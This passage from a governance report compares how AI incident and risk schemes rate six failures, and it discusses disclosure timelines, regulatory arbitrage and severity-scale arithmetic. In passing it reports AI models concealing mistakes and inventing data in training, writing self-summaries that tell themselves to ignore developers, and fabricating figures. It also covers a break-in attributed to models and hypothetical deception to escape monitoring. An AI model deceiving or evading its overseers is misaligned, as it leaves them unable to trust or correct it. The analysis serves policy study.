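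Any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment teams review it and put it on one of three tracks:

| Track | Time limit for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving other organisations | Longer, with no fixed limit reported |

An employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose an incident and is overruled can take the matter to senior leaders. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating. Security concerns and legal duties can also delay the details.

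The six cases that OpenAI published with the framework show how low its threshold is. In one, models tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing data during training. In another, an unreleased model wrote summaries that told itself to ignore messages from developers, and OpenAI found 27 of them. In a third, a model searched public code for leaked access keys, failed to get the information it needed, and made up earnings figures. On the published facts, each of these falls far short of the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, although the first two involve the kind of deception that could matter under California's law.

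The tracks do not rank incidents by severity. A break-in at another company would probably go on the slowest track, while a harmless lie during training could become public within six business days. The delay makes practical sense, since publishing details too early could expose the other company to further attacks, but it means the framework's firmest deadlines apply mainly to simpler cases.

The process also leaves the decision with OpenAI, which has not yet settled on objective criteria for what to disclose. It says it wants to develop them with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators. Legal reporting is separate. Under an internal response plan, OpenAI first assesses whether an event is a safety incident and how severe it is, then checks whether any law requires a report.

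### What regulators have done since

In the Commission's first public response to the break-in, on July 31, senior officials said that AI developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). After the wiki report in September, a spokesperson said the Commission was still in close contact with OpenAI, but announced no enforcement action.

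By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had also been involved in security incidents, for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

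These questions are broader than the definition of a serious incident, so they could alert the Commission to events that the companies did not think they had to report, although the companies will still supply the answers. In an open letter, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow the requests with the Act's stronger powers if necessary, from evaluations of models to fines and removal from the market. They also called for the EU to build its own capacity to check what developers tell it.

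## The six failures side by side

The six cases led to very different ratings, but some of the differences are not disagreements about how bad a failure is. The table uses three terms to separate a low rating from a missing one:

- "Low" means that the scheme rates the failure and puts it in one of its lower classes.
- "No class" means that the scheme could apply to this kind of product, model or event, but gives this case no rating.
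- "Outside" means that the scheme does not cover this kind of thing.

The state laws are from California, New York and Illinois. The last column uses NIST's risk assessment guide, as in the hiring case. Some entries are the most likely reading rather than a settled result.

| Failure | EU AI Act class | EU serious incident | State frontier laws | FDA device class | CVSS | Developers' capability policies | NIST guide |
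|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool accused of bias | High-risk | Possible, if it discriminated on a large scale | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside | High or low, depending on the employer |
| Software that misses sepsis | High-risk | Yes, if a patient dies or suffers serious harm | Outside | Probably Class II, but Epic's model has no class | Outside | Outside | User decides |
| Chatbot that encourages self-harm | Low, unless the ban applies | Yes, if it led to a death | No class | Outside | Outside | No class | User decides |
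| EchoLeak | Low | No class | No class | Outside | Critical or high | Outside | User decides |
| Model that could help make a biological weapon | Systemic risk | No class | No class | Outside | Outside | High at OpenAI | User decides |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Systemic risk for a released model; unreleased models may be outside | Disputed | Unclear | Outside | Outside | High; critics argue for Critical | User decides |

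Only three of the 42 cells contain a low rating, and one of those depends on the employer. Six cells are "No class" and 15 are "Outside". The counts would differ with other columns, but in this table, when a failure seems to be rated low under a scheme, it has usually not been rated at all.

The reason for a missing rating matters. If the state laws had a lower threshold for harm, they could cover a single death linked to a chatbot. They would still not cover the hiring tool, because they do not count lost job opportunities as harm. Epic's sepsis model has no FDA class because Epic had not put it through review.

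### Failures that change places

Two schemes put a pair of failures in opposite order only if both schemes could apply to both failures. CVSS rates EchoLeak but not the hiring tool, so it does not rank the leak above the tool. Three pairs do change places:

- The chatbot death and the break-in. The death fits the EU's definition of a serious incident, while the break-in's status is disputed. In California the death is far below the floor, but the break-in could be reportable if the models deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.
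- The chatbot death and the model with biological capabilities. The EU's definition covers the death but not the capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates the capability as High and probably would not track the risk of suicide.
- The hiring tool and the chatbot. The AI Act puts the hiring tool in a higher tier. But one death can be a serious incident, while discrimination counts only on a large scale, according to the Commission's draft. The order therefore changes within a single law.

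The schemes agree most about sepsis software. The FDA would probably put it in the second of three classes, the international grid and EU device guidance in the third of four, and the AI Act in the second-strictest of four tiers, each one step below the top. But the ratings are not independent, because EU guidance matches its device classes to the international grid and the AI Act relies on the device rules.

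The schemes also agree about the largest disasters. A biological attack that killed 10,000 people would exceed every numerical floor in the earlier cases, including the "thousands" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The floors lead to different ratings only for smaller events.

Security risks can also change places from one ranking to another. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compares two rankings of 20 risks in software built on language models. About 29 practitioners scored the risks by importance, and Lambros and Wilson then ranked them by how often they appeared in 6,639 incident records, after correcting for labeling errors.

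The two rankings had a weighted kappa of 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The 90% interval ran from −0.16 to 0.57, so chance could explain the result.

| Risk | Rank by experts | Rank by incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides a model's instructions | 1 | 12 |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 |

Disclosure of sensitive information, the category closest to EchoLeak, was near the top of both rankings. The rankings differ elsewhere partly because one ranks risks by importance and the other by frequency, and good defences can keep a dangerous attack rare. The incident ranking is also uncertain. Lambros and Wilson estimated that only 13% of the labels for one category were correct. More than a third of the records, including those about biased hiring tools, did not fit any of the 20 risks.

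### Why the ratings differ

The ratings differ partly because the schemes classify different things. Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw critical under CVSS, while the AI Act classifies the assistant that contained it by use, which puts the assistant in the transparency tier.

Schemes also differ in whether they require actual harm. OpenAI can rate a model as High because it could help someone make a biological weapon, but that ability is not a serious incident under the AI Act. Gomez and colleagues argue that authorities should act before harm occurs if three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the result. International health rules provide a precedent by requiring countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

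An AI developer may see a user getting help with a weapon but not know what the user does next, and the authorities may learn of the injuries without seeing the conversation. The three conditions therefore fit a model better when it has helped a real attacker than when it has only shown the ability in a test.

Likelihood explains the gap in the hiring case, because NIST's guide takes account of how many errors each employer expects and the AI Act's tiers do not.

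The single death in the chatbot case meets the EU's definition but is far below the number California's general threshold requires. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a data breach that affects 10,000 people and causes documented psychological harm but also falls below California's threshold. EU rules for financial companies set several lower thresholds, such as a disruption that lasts more than 24 hours, affects two or more member states or costs more than €100,000.

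The number of entries in an incident database can differ widely from the number of cases they cover. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025, which the model estimated covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Most entries described one person or one safety test, while three combined many cases.

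The same researchers found 1,460 incidents in that database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor, although the two probably use many of the same sources. The monitor can record an event twice if news articles about it appear more than four days apart. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor gives each event the most common label among its articles, so an "incident" becomes a "hazard" if two of its three articles describe a hazard.

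A company can find a classification harder to accept when it triggers a more burdensome duty. In the break-in case, a report to the AI Office requires paperwork, while a Critical rating under OpenAI's policy requires a halt to development. OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in even though its duty to do so is disputed. It did not tell a journalist whether the models were Critical. The difference in burden may help explain this, but OpenAI could also have been unsure of the rating.

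### Which gaps are contradictions

Two ratings contradict each other if they apply to the same thing, measure the same property and cannot both be right. Most of the gaps in the main table fail this test:

| Ratings | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak scores 9.3 and 7.5 | Contradiction | Two raters used the same version of CVSS on the same flaw |
| EchoLeak is critical, but the assistant is in a low tier | Different questions | One rating is about a flaw and the other about a use |
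| The hiring tool's risk is high at one employer and low at another | Different questions | The employers expect different numbers of errors |
| A biological capability is High but not a serious incident | Different questions | One scheme covers possible harm and the other actual harm |
| A chatbot death is a serious incident in the EU but has no class in California | Disagreement about policy | Both definitions help decide which events governments should hear about |
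| The break-in was reportable under EU law, or was not | Contradiction | Lawyers and researchers read the same law differently |
| Sepsis alerts need a device class, but Epic's model has none | Gap in enforcement | The rules do not conflict |

A company can comply with both EU and California rules while reporting an event to only one of the two governments. It still has to assess the event under both sets of rules, and the two governments will receive different evidence about the same technology.

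Sidhu and colleagues argue that one database can use several taxonomies at once, but lawmakers must eventually reconcile conflicting legal definitions. Legal definitions can converge. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set the floor at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the state later adopted California's definition.

The distinction is useful, but a voluntary scale can become binding. If a contract sets repair deadlines by CVSS score, two inconsistent scores cause the same kind of friction as two conflicting laws.

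CSET warns in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* that separate rules for each state or industry are likely to produce inconsistent data that may be unsuitable for statistics. It recommends a standard classification with room for the needs of each field. Hospitals and banks could then record events in the same way and still have different priorities.

### What crosswalks can translate

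A crosswalk matches the requirements of one framework to those of another. NIST has published several between its AI framework and international standards. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) compares the NIST framework with the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It sorts the overlapping requirements into eight areas, such as data quality and human oversight. A bank could use one bias evaluation of its credit-scoring system as evidence under all three.

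An assessor can reuse evidence from one framework in another, but not the rating. A system can be high-risk under EU law while an assessment under NIST's framework finds a fairly modest risk, or the reverse. For example, software that prioritizes medical scans for a radiologist remains high-risk in the EU even if the hospital measures a low remaining risk. Dhiman therefore recommends recording each verdict separately instead of averaging them.

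Similarly, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an organisation has a suitable management system, not that a particular product meets the AI Act. Companies will get a legal presumption of compliance only by following official EU standards that are still in preparation.

Nobody has yet tested Dhiman's full system in a field study, so the promised reduction in paperwork is plausible but unproven. The warning about ratings is better supported because it follows from how the frameworks define risk.

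### Developers' thresholds and risk standards

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk standards. The researchers found that the standards link risk criteria directly to consequences and likelihood, while the developers' thresholds mostly left that link implicit.

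The tiers within one policy may therefore not be comparable. A High rating for biology and a High rating for cybersecurity might represent very different combinations of severity and probability. Comparing tiers between two companies is even harder, because their definitions and baselines also differ.

Aviation limits catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,155 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. Most AI developers instead describe a scenario in words, which is much less precise. Without comparable data, a numerical limit for AI could look more reliable than it is, but developers could still explain how severe and how likely they think each scenario is.

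Some policies have changed since that comparison. Google DeepMind's 2026 version defines its critical level by expected harm, which is closer to the standards, but still gives no number.

Following the standards would not remove every difference, because they define risk differently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that ISO 31000, a general standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can include opportunities. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety guide, defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A possible fine for a developer would be a risk under ISO 31000 but not, by itself, under Guide 51.

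### How often raters agree

Some differences come from the raters and not the schemes. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot study in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified the same 10 incidents, using the same instructions as the tracker's language model. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.56 for the AI Act's tiers but 0.31 for severity. The severity scale rates 10 types of harm from "negligible" to "catastrophic" using criteria that MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* describes as quantifiable, so adding numbers to a scale does not guarantee agreement.

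Raters in other studies had different tasks. In *Farsight* (2024), which studied a tool for people designing AI applications, seven raters judged the severity and likelihood of 895 possible harms. Mengesha and colleagues tested whether raters agreed that an incident matched a precise description. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two people sorted 300 records by how organisations and authorities had responded.

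| Study | What raters judged | Kappa between people | Kappa between models and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Severity of harm | 0.31 | At least 0.31 for several models |
| MIT | AI Act tier | 0.56 | Below 0 for four of eight models at first |
| *Farsight* | Severity of possible harms | 0.09 | Not reported |
| *Farsight* | Likelihood of possible harms | 0.14 | Not reported |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Match with a description of self-driving car accidents | 0.56 | 0.69 |
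| Mengesha and colleagues | Match with a description of chatbots and self-harm | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| *When AI Fails, What's Next?* | Whether courts or police intervened | 0.91 | Not included here |

People agreed more about what had happened than about how bad it was. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) found a similar pattern when three people labelled five AI security incidents. They disagreed most about harm, although two of them had much less experience than the third.

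The kappas are only roughly comparable. The raters in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* agreed on 291 of 300 records about whether the response included protections against conflicts of interest, but their kappa was 0.17 because very few records had that label. *Farsight* used harms that had not happened, which are probably harder to judge.

Clearer instructions may help. After MIT revised its explanation of the AI Act's tiers, the model Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human level of agreement on every taxonomy. But MIT developed the revisions using the same 10 incidents, so the model could do worse on new ones.

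If one database calls an incident "moderate" and another calls it "severe", the difference may therefore come from the raters. Raters agreed more on AI Act tiers, which suggests that a list of uses is easier to apply than a scale of harm. But with only 10 incidents, changing one label would move the rate of exact agreement on tiers by 10 percentage points.

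## Whether companies can choose the lighter rule

When two schemes rate the same product differently, its maker may be able to choose between them. Regulatory arbitrage means designing, describing or locating a product so that a lighter rule applies, without making the product safer. A company can also end up under a lighter rule without trying to, so a low rating alone is not evidence of arbitrage.

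### What would show regulatory arbitrage

A convincing case needs evidence of three things:

1. A lighter rule was available.
2. The company changed something to get it, such as the product's design, description or launch date.
3. The risk did not fall.

Without the last condition, the test would also apply to companies that respond to a rule as lawmakers hoped. For example, a vendor might stop scoring job applicants so that its software leaves the EU's high-risk tier. It would have changed the product to get a lighter rule, but the software would also have less power over people's careers.

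The second condition separates arbitrage from a gap in the law. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California decided the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI did not have to change anything to get this result. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, considers the veto a mistake.

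### A precedent from banking

Researchers have measured arbitrage more precisely in banking. In *Securitization without Risk Transfer* (2013), Viral Acharya, Philipp Schnabl and Gustavo Suarez studied conduits, companies that banks set up to hold loans and other assets. The conduits sold short-term debt to investors, and the banks guaranteed most of it. By July 2007 this debt had reached about $1.3 trillion.

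For every $100 of ordinary loans on its own books, a bank generally needed $8 of capital to absorb losses. If a conduit held the loans and the bank gave a "liquidity guarantee", US regulators counted only 10% of the guaranteed amount, so the bank needed $0.80. The guarantee officially covered a shortage of cash, not bad loans, but it usually paid investors before the loans formally defaulted, so the bank kept most of the risk.

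The economists' evidence covers all three conditions:

- Spanish and Portuguese regulators required the same capital whether a bank or its conduit held the assets, and banks there did not sponsor these conduits. This suggests that the lighter rule attracted banks elsewhere.
- When investors began to withdraw in August 2007, share prices fell further at banks with more exposure to conduits.
- Only 2.5% of the debt outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted by the end of 2008. Most of the losses stayed with the banks.

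Spanish and Portuguese banks may have differed in other ways, so the comparison between countries is not a controlled experiment. But nobody has comparable data for AI, because AI has no equivalent of a bank's capital ratio and developers publish little about losses.

### The evidence for five routes

The table grades five ways an AI company might get a lighter rule. "Shown" would mean there is evidence for all three conditions. "Plausible" means the route is open and some known conduct is consistent with it, but at least one condition is unproven. "Absent" means there is no known example.

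| Route | What the company could gain | What the evidence lacks | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording the intended purpose | A lower device class, or none; a lower AI Act tier | A company that reworded its product for this reason | Plausible |
| Self-assessment under Article 6(3) | An exemption from the high-risk tier | Any record of how companies use it once the duties apply | Absent |
| Staying below a computing threshold | No frontier-model status in three US states | Evidence that a company limited its computing for this reason | Plausible |
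| Launching elsewhere or later | Another country's rules, or fewer duties before release | A launch that moved to get a lighter severity rule | Plausible |
| Reading its own policy narrowly | Fewer required safeguards | Agreement on what the policy required and what the model could do | Plausible |

### Wording the intended purpose

Whether a mental health chatbot is a medical device or a wellness product can depend on how its maker describes it. Suppose a company stops advertising a chatbot as a treatment for depression and instead advertises it as help with everyday stress. If the company does this to avoid device review, and the same patients keep using the same model, it meets all three conditions.

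No case this clear is known. ChatGPT is outside the device rules even though some suicidal people use it. But OpenAI has offered it as a general assistant from the start, so there was no change of wording.

A disclaimer will not always let a company avoid a rule. Sales materials also count under the AI Act, so a company could not easily advertise a tool for use in hiring and then rule out that use in its terms.

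Rule changes offer a better way to look for companies choosing the lighter rule. Since January 2026 the FDA has applied lighter rules to some software that predicts heart problems, but not if it predicts them within the next 24 hours. If makers relabeled the same urgent alerts as longer-term forecasts, researchers could compare the old and new descriptions and check whether doctors still used the software in emergencies.

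### Self-assessment under Article 6(3)

Providers decide for themselves whether a listed system qualifies for the Article 6(3) exemption. They have an incentive to decide that it does, since the exemption will save them work. But the high-risk duties for listed uses do not start until December 2027, so there is no record yet of how providers decide once those duties apply.

Providers that claim the exemption must register their systems, so researchers will have a record to study. Outside assessors could reclassify a random sample of all registered systems, whether or not their providers claimed the exemption. Some disagreements would be honest, because even trained reviewers agree only moderately on AI Act tiers. Honest mistakes should place some systems too high and others too low. If nearly all the mistakes favoured the provider, that would be much stronger evidence of arbitrage.

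A company that never admits its system is on the list would not appear in such a sample. Regulators would have to find these systems in other ways, such as through advertisements or customers' complaints.

### Staying below a computing threshold

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Some of these models advanced the frontier of what AI can do. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that the figure reportedly includes reinforcement learning and other later training. That matters because California counts later training towards the total.

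The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a Claude model below that threshold deceived Anthropic to escape monitoring, the deception would not be a critical safety incident in those states, however capable the model was. Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer if it had trained any model above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, who commented on the post, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, are probably above it.

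Nesov's estimates also show how a fixed threshold loses its reach. Suppose Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and newer methods get three times as much out of each operation. An equally capable model would then need:

(3 × 10^26) ÷ 3 = 10^26 operations

The state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so this one would narrowly fall outside them. Both inputs are guesses, but any improvement in training efficiency has the same effect, because a given level of ability then takes less compute to reach while the legal threshold stays the same.

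This does not show why Anthropic used the amount of computing it did. More efficient training saves money, so developers would pursue it even if no law mentioned computing. Anthropic also said that many of the models used considerably less than 10^26 operations. A company that wanted only to stay under the threshold could have used almost that many.

It would be better evidence of arbitrage if many models were trained with just under 10^26 operations and very few with just over, since costs alone are unlikely to produce a gap at exactly that number. Economists look for similar clusters around tax thresholds. To look for one among AI models, outsiders would need reliable compute totals from several developers, and Kaplan says public estimates of the compute used to train Claude have typically been too high.

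The simplest response would be to lower the threshold, for example to the EU's 10^25 operations, but the idea has opponents in the US. On November 30, 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said that a proposed cutoff of 10^25 could impose costs on smaller developers and give richer laboratories an advantage. Sacks put leading models at roughly 10^27, about 100 times the cutoff, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

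Kaplan's statement four days later weakens that comparison, because a leading model trained with less than 10^26 operations used less than ten times the proposed cutoff. The concern about smaller developers remains, since a lower cutoff would cover more of them. As training methods improve, capable models would eventually fall below it too.

Another approach is to measure what training achieves. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model captures patterns in text after its first stage of training. A developer would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Unlike a computing threshold, a loss limit would account for more efficient pretraining. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage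 that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could therefore make a model more capable at that stage without coming closer to the limit.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The state is also considering stronger rules, and *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in November.

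### Launching elsewhere or later

Companies sometimes keep products out of a market because of its rules. In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would withhold its next multimodal AI model, which could process images as well as text, from the EU because of the EU's "unpredictable" regulatory environment. The main dispute was over the use of personal data for training, not a severity class. Meta had already planned to release the model elsewhere, so withholding it from the EU reduced the number of people exposed to it but did not move anyone to a lighter rule.

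A company would more clearly be choosing the lighter rule if it moved a risky trial from the EU to a country with weaker rules and tested the same product on as many people there. No such case is known for the schemes compared here.

Delaying a model's release can also help a company. If Küsters is right that the EU's reporting duty for general-purpose models begins only when a model is on the market, a developer could use a powerful model internally for months without having to report. The Hugging Face break-in shows that an unreleased model can affect outsiders. But developers have ordinary reasons to test a model before releasing it, and releasing it early would be a poor way to make it safer.

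In the EU, a high-risk system already on the market before the duties start in December 2027 may be exempt from them until its design changes significantly, so companies can benefit from launching early. A rush of launches shortly before that date, followed by unusually few updates, would be a warning sign that companies were avoiding the duties.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The most detailed allegation that a company chose a lighter rule concerns how OpenAI read its own policy. In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity.

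OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the three tests behind that rating. The model had to solve professional hacking puzzles, exploit known kinds of flaws in web applications and carry out complete attacks on a simulated network. It was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, although it scored 87% on the web application test, close to GPT-5.3-Codex's 90%. OpenAI considers passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for the High level. It applied the rating as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

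Because of the rating, OpenAI withheld unrestricted access for high-risk cybersecurity work, delayed the full programming interface that would let customers automate the model at scale, and set up a programme for vetted security professionals (Fortune, 2026).

The dispute is about another set of safeguards, which protect against the model itself acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's policy required these safeguards for a High cybersecurity rating and that OpenAI had released the model without them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, sets out both positions:

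| Point in dispute | Critics | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| When the policy requires the safeguards | Whenever a model is High for cybersecurity | Only if the model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods |
| Whether the wording was clear | Nathan Calvin of Encode did not find it ambiguous | It was ambiguous, and the model's safety report clarified it |
| Whether the model had long-range autonomy | OpenAI cannot prove that it did not, and an earlier model already led benchmarks for autonomous work | Indirect tests did not show it, and internal experts agreed |
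| When to settle an unclear rule | Before releasing the model | OpenAI published its clarification with the release |

The disagreement has legal consequences because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety policies they publish and forbids misleading statements about compliance. A violation could cost OpenAI millions of dollars. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

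OpenAI seems to have used different burdens of proof for the two abilities. It treated the model as High for hacking because it could not rule that level out. For autonomy, it relied on tests that had not shown the ability, while acknowledging that it had no definitive way to measure it. The difference could be reasonable if the autonomy results were well below the level of concern, since the hacking results had passed every threshold. But applying the same caution to autonomy might have required the extra safeguards.

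According to the system card, the model also makes coherent progress "across long horizons". This may be less demanding than what OpenAI means by long-range autonomy, but it makes the exact definition of that term more important.

This case is the strongest of the five. OpenAI's reading meant fewer safeguards, and limits on customers' access would not by themselves stop a misaligned model from deceiving OpenAI. But the case lacks evidence that OpenAI adopted the reading to avoid the safeguards. Earlier drafts of the policy, or records of how staff interpreted it before the model's tests, could help settle whether it did. The models in the July break-in reportedly worked independently for days, but they were later models, so the incident does not help answer that question.

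A developer can also get a lighter rule lawfully, and more easily, by changing its safety plan. As the Midas Project's founder told Nolan, a developer can choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it does not violate the plan or lie about it. OpenAI could have written the condition about autonomy into its policy before the launch without making the model any safer.

### Clauses tied to rivals' conduct

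Some companies state in advance when they may weaken their requirements. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the reduction, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

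The argument for such a clause is that strict safeguards achieve less when attackers can use another model. Blocking biology questions would still inconvenience vaccine researchers but might stop few attackers. Anthropic made a related argument when it replaced its earlier commitments in February 2026.

The condition that OpenAI keep its safeguards stricter than its rival's slows a race to weaker safeguards but does not set a minimum. Hypothetically, if OpenAI blocks 99% of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 80%, OpenAI could go down to 85% and still be stricter. If another company then released a model that blocked 50%, OpenAI could go down to 55%. Each reduction might add little risk compared with the models already available, while the total risk kept growing.

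OpenAI's use of the clause would not clearly meet the test for arbitrage, because a rival's decision would make the lighter rule available. It could be legal under SB 53, which requires a developer to follow its published policy, including any exceptions. OpenAI must announce a change, so outsiders can see when it uses this exception, but they cannot see when a company quietly adopts a narrow reading.

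### Evidence against a general pattern

OpenAI has also done more than the rules clearly required. It reported the German wiki incident to the Commission, although the event may not have met the definition of a serious incident. Hennis notes that providers have commercial reasons to read that definition narrowly. The example is better evidence about reporting than about more burdensome duties, such as halting development.

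OpenAI also wrote one document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how it complies with the law in both California and the EU. A company that wanted the lightest treatment in each place might prefer two documents, because officials can more easily notice inconsistent claims within a single document. However, a shared document can apply one region's assumptions to the other. OpenAI's framework uses a severity floor like California's, although the AI Act has no such floor for systemic risk.

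Lawmakers have removed some of the differences. New York gave up a more lenient casualty threshold when it adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident, a change that Sidhu and colleagues describe. Illinois uses the same definition. *Regulating the Frontier*, a 2026 report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, finds that all three laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. A developer therefore has little to gain by choosing one of these states over another.

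The drawback of this convergence is that the three states also share the 10^26 threshold, so a model below it falls outside all three laws. Different thresholds would be harder to avoid all at once, but developers would have to check each model against more rules.

### Different rules as experiments

Some variety in the rules may be worth keeping because nobody yet knows which work best. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that lawmakers may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early but may leave serious risks unaddressed if they wait. The evidence SB 53 produces is meant to ease this dilemma. AEI similarly considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

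Variety in rules does not automatically produce useful evidence. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to Illinois and 15 days to report the same incident to California, but the same large developers operate in both states. A developer that must report to Illinois within 72 hours has little reason to wait another 12 days before telling California, so we would learn little about the effect of a longer deadline from comparing the two states.

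If careful companies choose a strict rule and careless ones choose a lenient one, the strict rule will look effective even if it changes nothing. The banking study was more informative because regulators in Spain and Portugal imposed the stricter capital rule, and banks could not easily change their home country.

AI regulators could make a fairer comparison by using the same definition of an incident and varying a duty that companies cannot choose. For example, a regulator could randomly select half of the reported incidents for an outside investigation and compare how often similar failures recur. There might be too few serious incidents for a clear answer, so the test would work better if it included near misses. If each regulator used its own definition of an incident, a lower count in one place could mean either fewer failures or a narrower definition.

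## What arithmetic a severity scale allows

Regulators would have to combine many severity ratings into one figure, such as an average, to compare AI systems or learn which rules work. That figure is meaningful only if the scale allows the arithmetic used to calculate it, and most severity scales allow very little arithmetic.

### Four kinds of scale

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, by the psychologist Stevens (1946), classifies scales by how far someone can change the numbers without losing what they represent. Numbers on a scale that allows more of these changes carry less information.

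| Scale | What the numbers show | Changes that do no damage | Calculations it permits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Which category something is in | Any swap of labels | Counts, most common category | Types of harm |
| Ordinal | Order | Any new labels in the same order | Median, percentiles | Minor, moderate, severe |
| Interval | Order and distance | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Mean, standard deviation | Temperature in Celsius |
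| Ratio | Order, distance and a true zero | Multiplying by a positive constant | Ratios, such as "twice as many" | Deaths, money |

Each scale also permits the calculations in the rows above it.

Severity labels usually form an ordinal scale, so a "severe" harm could be twice as bad as a "moderate" one or a thousand times as bad. Death counts are on a ratio scale, but a scheme that converts them into levels from 1 to 5 loses the ratios between them.

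### An average that depends on the labels

Suppose system A has three incidents, each rated 3 on a five-level scale, and system B has three rated 1, 1 and 5. Replacing the labels 1 to 5 with 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 preserves their order, so the new labels are equally valid on an ordinal scale.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Original ratings | 3, 3, 3 | 1, 1, 5 |
| Average | 3 | 2.33 |
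| New labels | 100, 100, 100 | 1, 1, 10,000 |
| Average | 100 | 3,334 |

A has the higher average with the original labels and B with the new ones, although nothing about the incidents has changed.

With both sets of labels, A has the higher median, or middle rating, but B has the higher worst rating. Both comparisons are valid on an ordinal scale, so the scale alone cannot determine which system is worse. The US standard FIPS 199 uses only the worst rating, so the distances between levels don't matter.

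Sometimes the choice of labels doesn't affect which average is higher. If A's ratings were 3, 3 and 5, and both lists were sorted from mildest to worst, each of A's incidents would be at least as severe as the matching incident in B. A would then have the higher average with any labels that increase with severity.

In the original example, whether A has done more harm in total depends on how much worse the higher levels are. If a level 3 harm is three times as bad as a level 1 harm, A has done more harm as long as a level 5 harm is less than seven times as bad as a level 1 harm.

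### How strict the rules should be

Stevens did not want to ban averages of ordinal data, because they often lead to "fruitful results". But he warned that such averages are wrong to the extent that the gaps between levels are unequal.

Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, argue that choosing statistics by type of scale does not work in practice. They retell a story by the statistician Frederic Lord, in which someone accuses a professor of selling unusually low football shirt numbers to first-year students. Shirt numbers are only names, but a statistician can still test the accusation by averaging them. They also cite simulations in which treating ordinal data as interval data made little difference for typical datasets.

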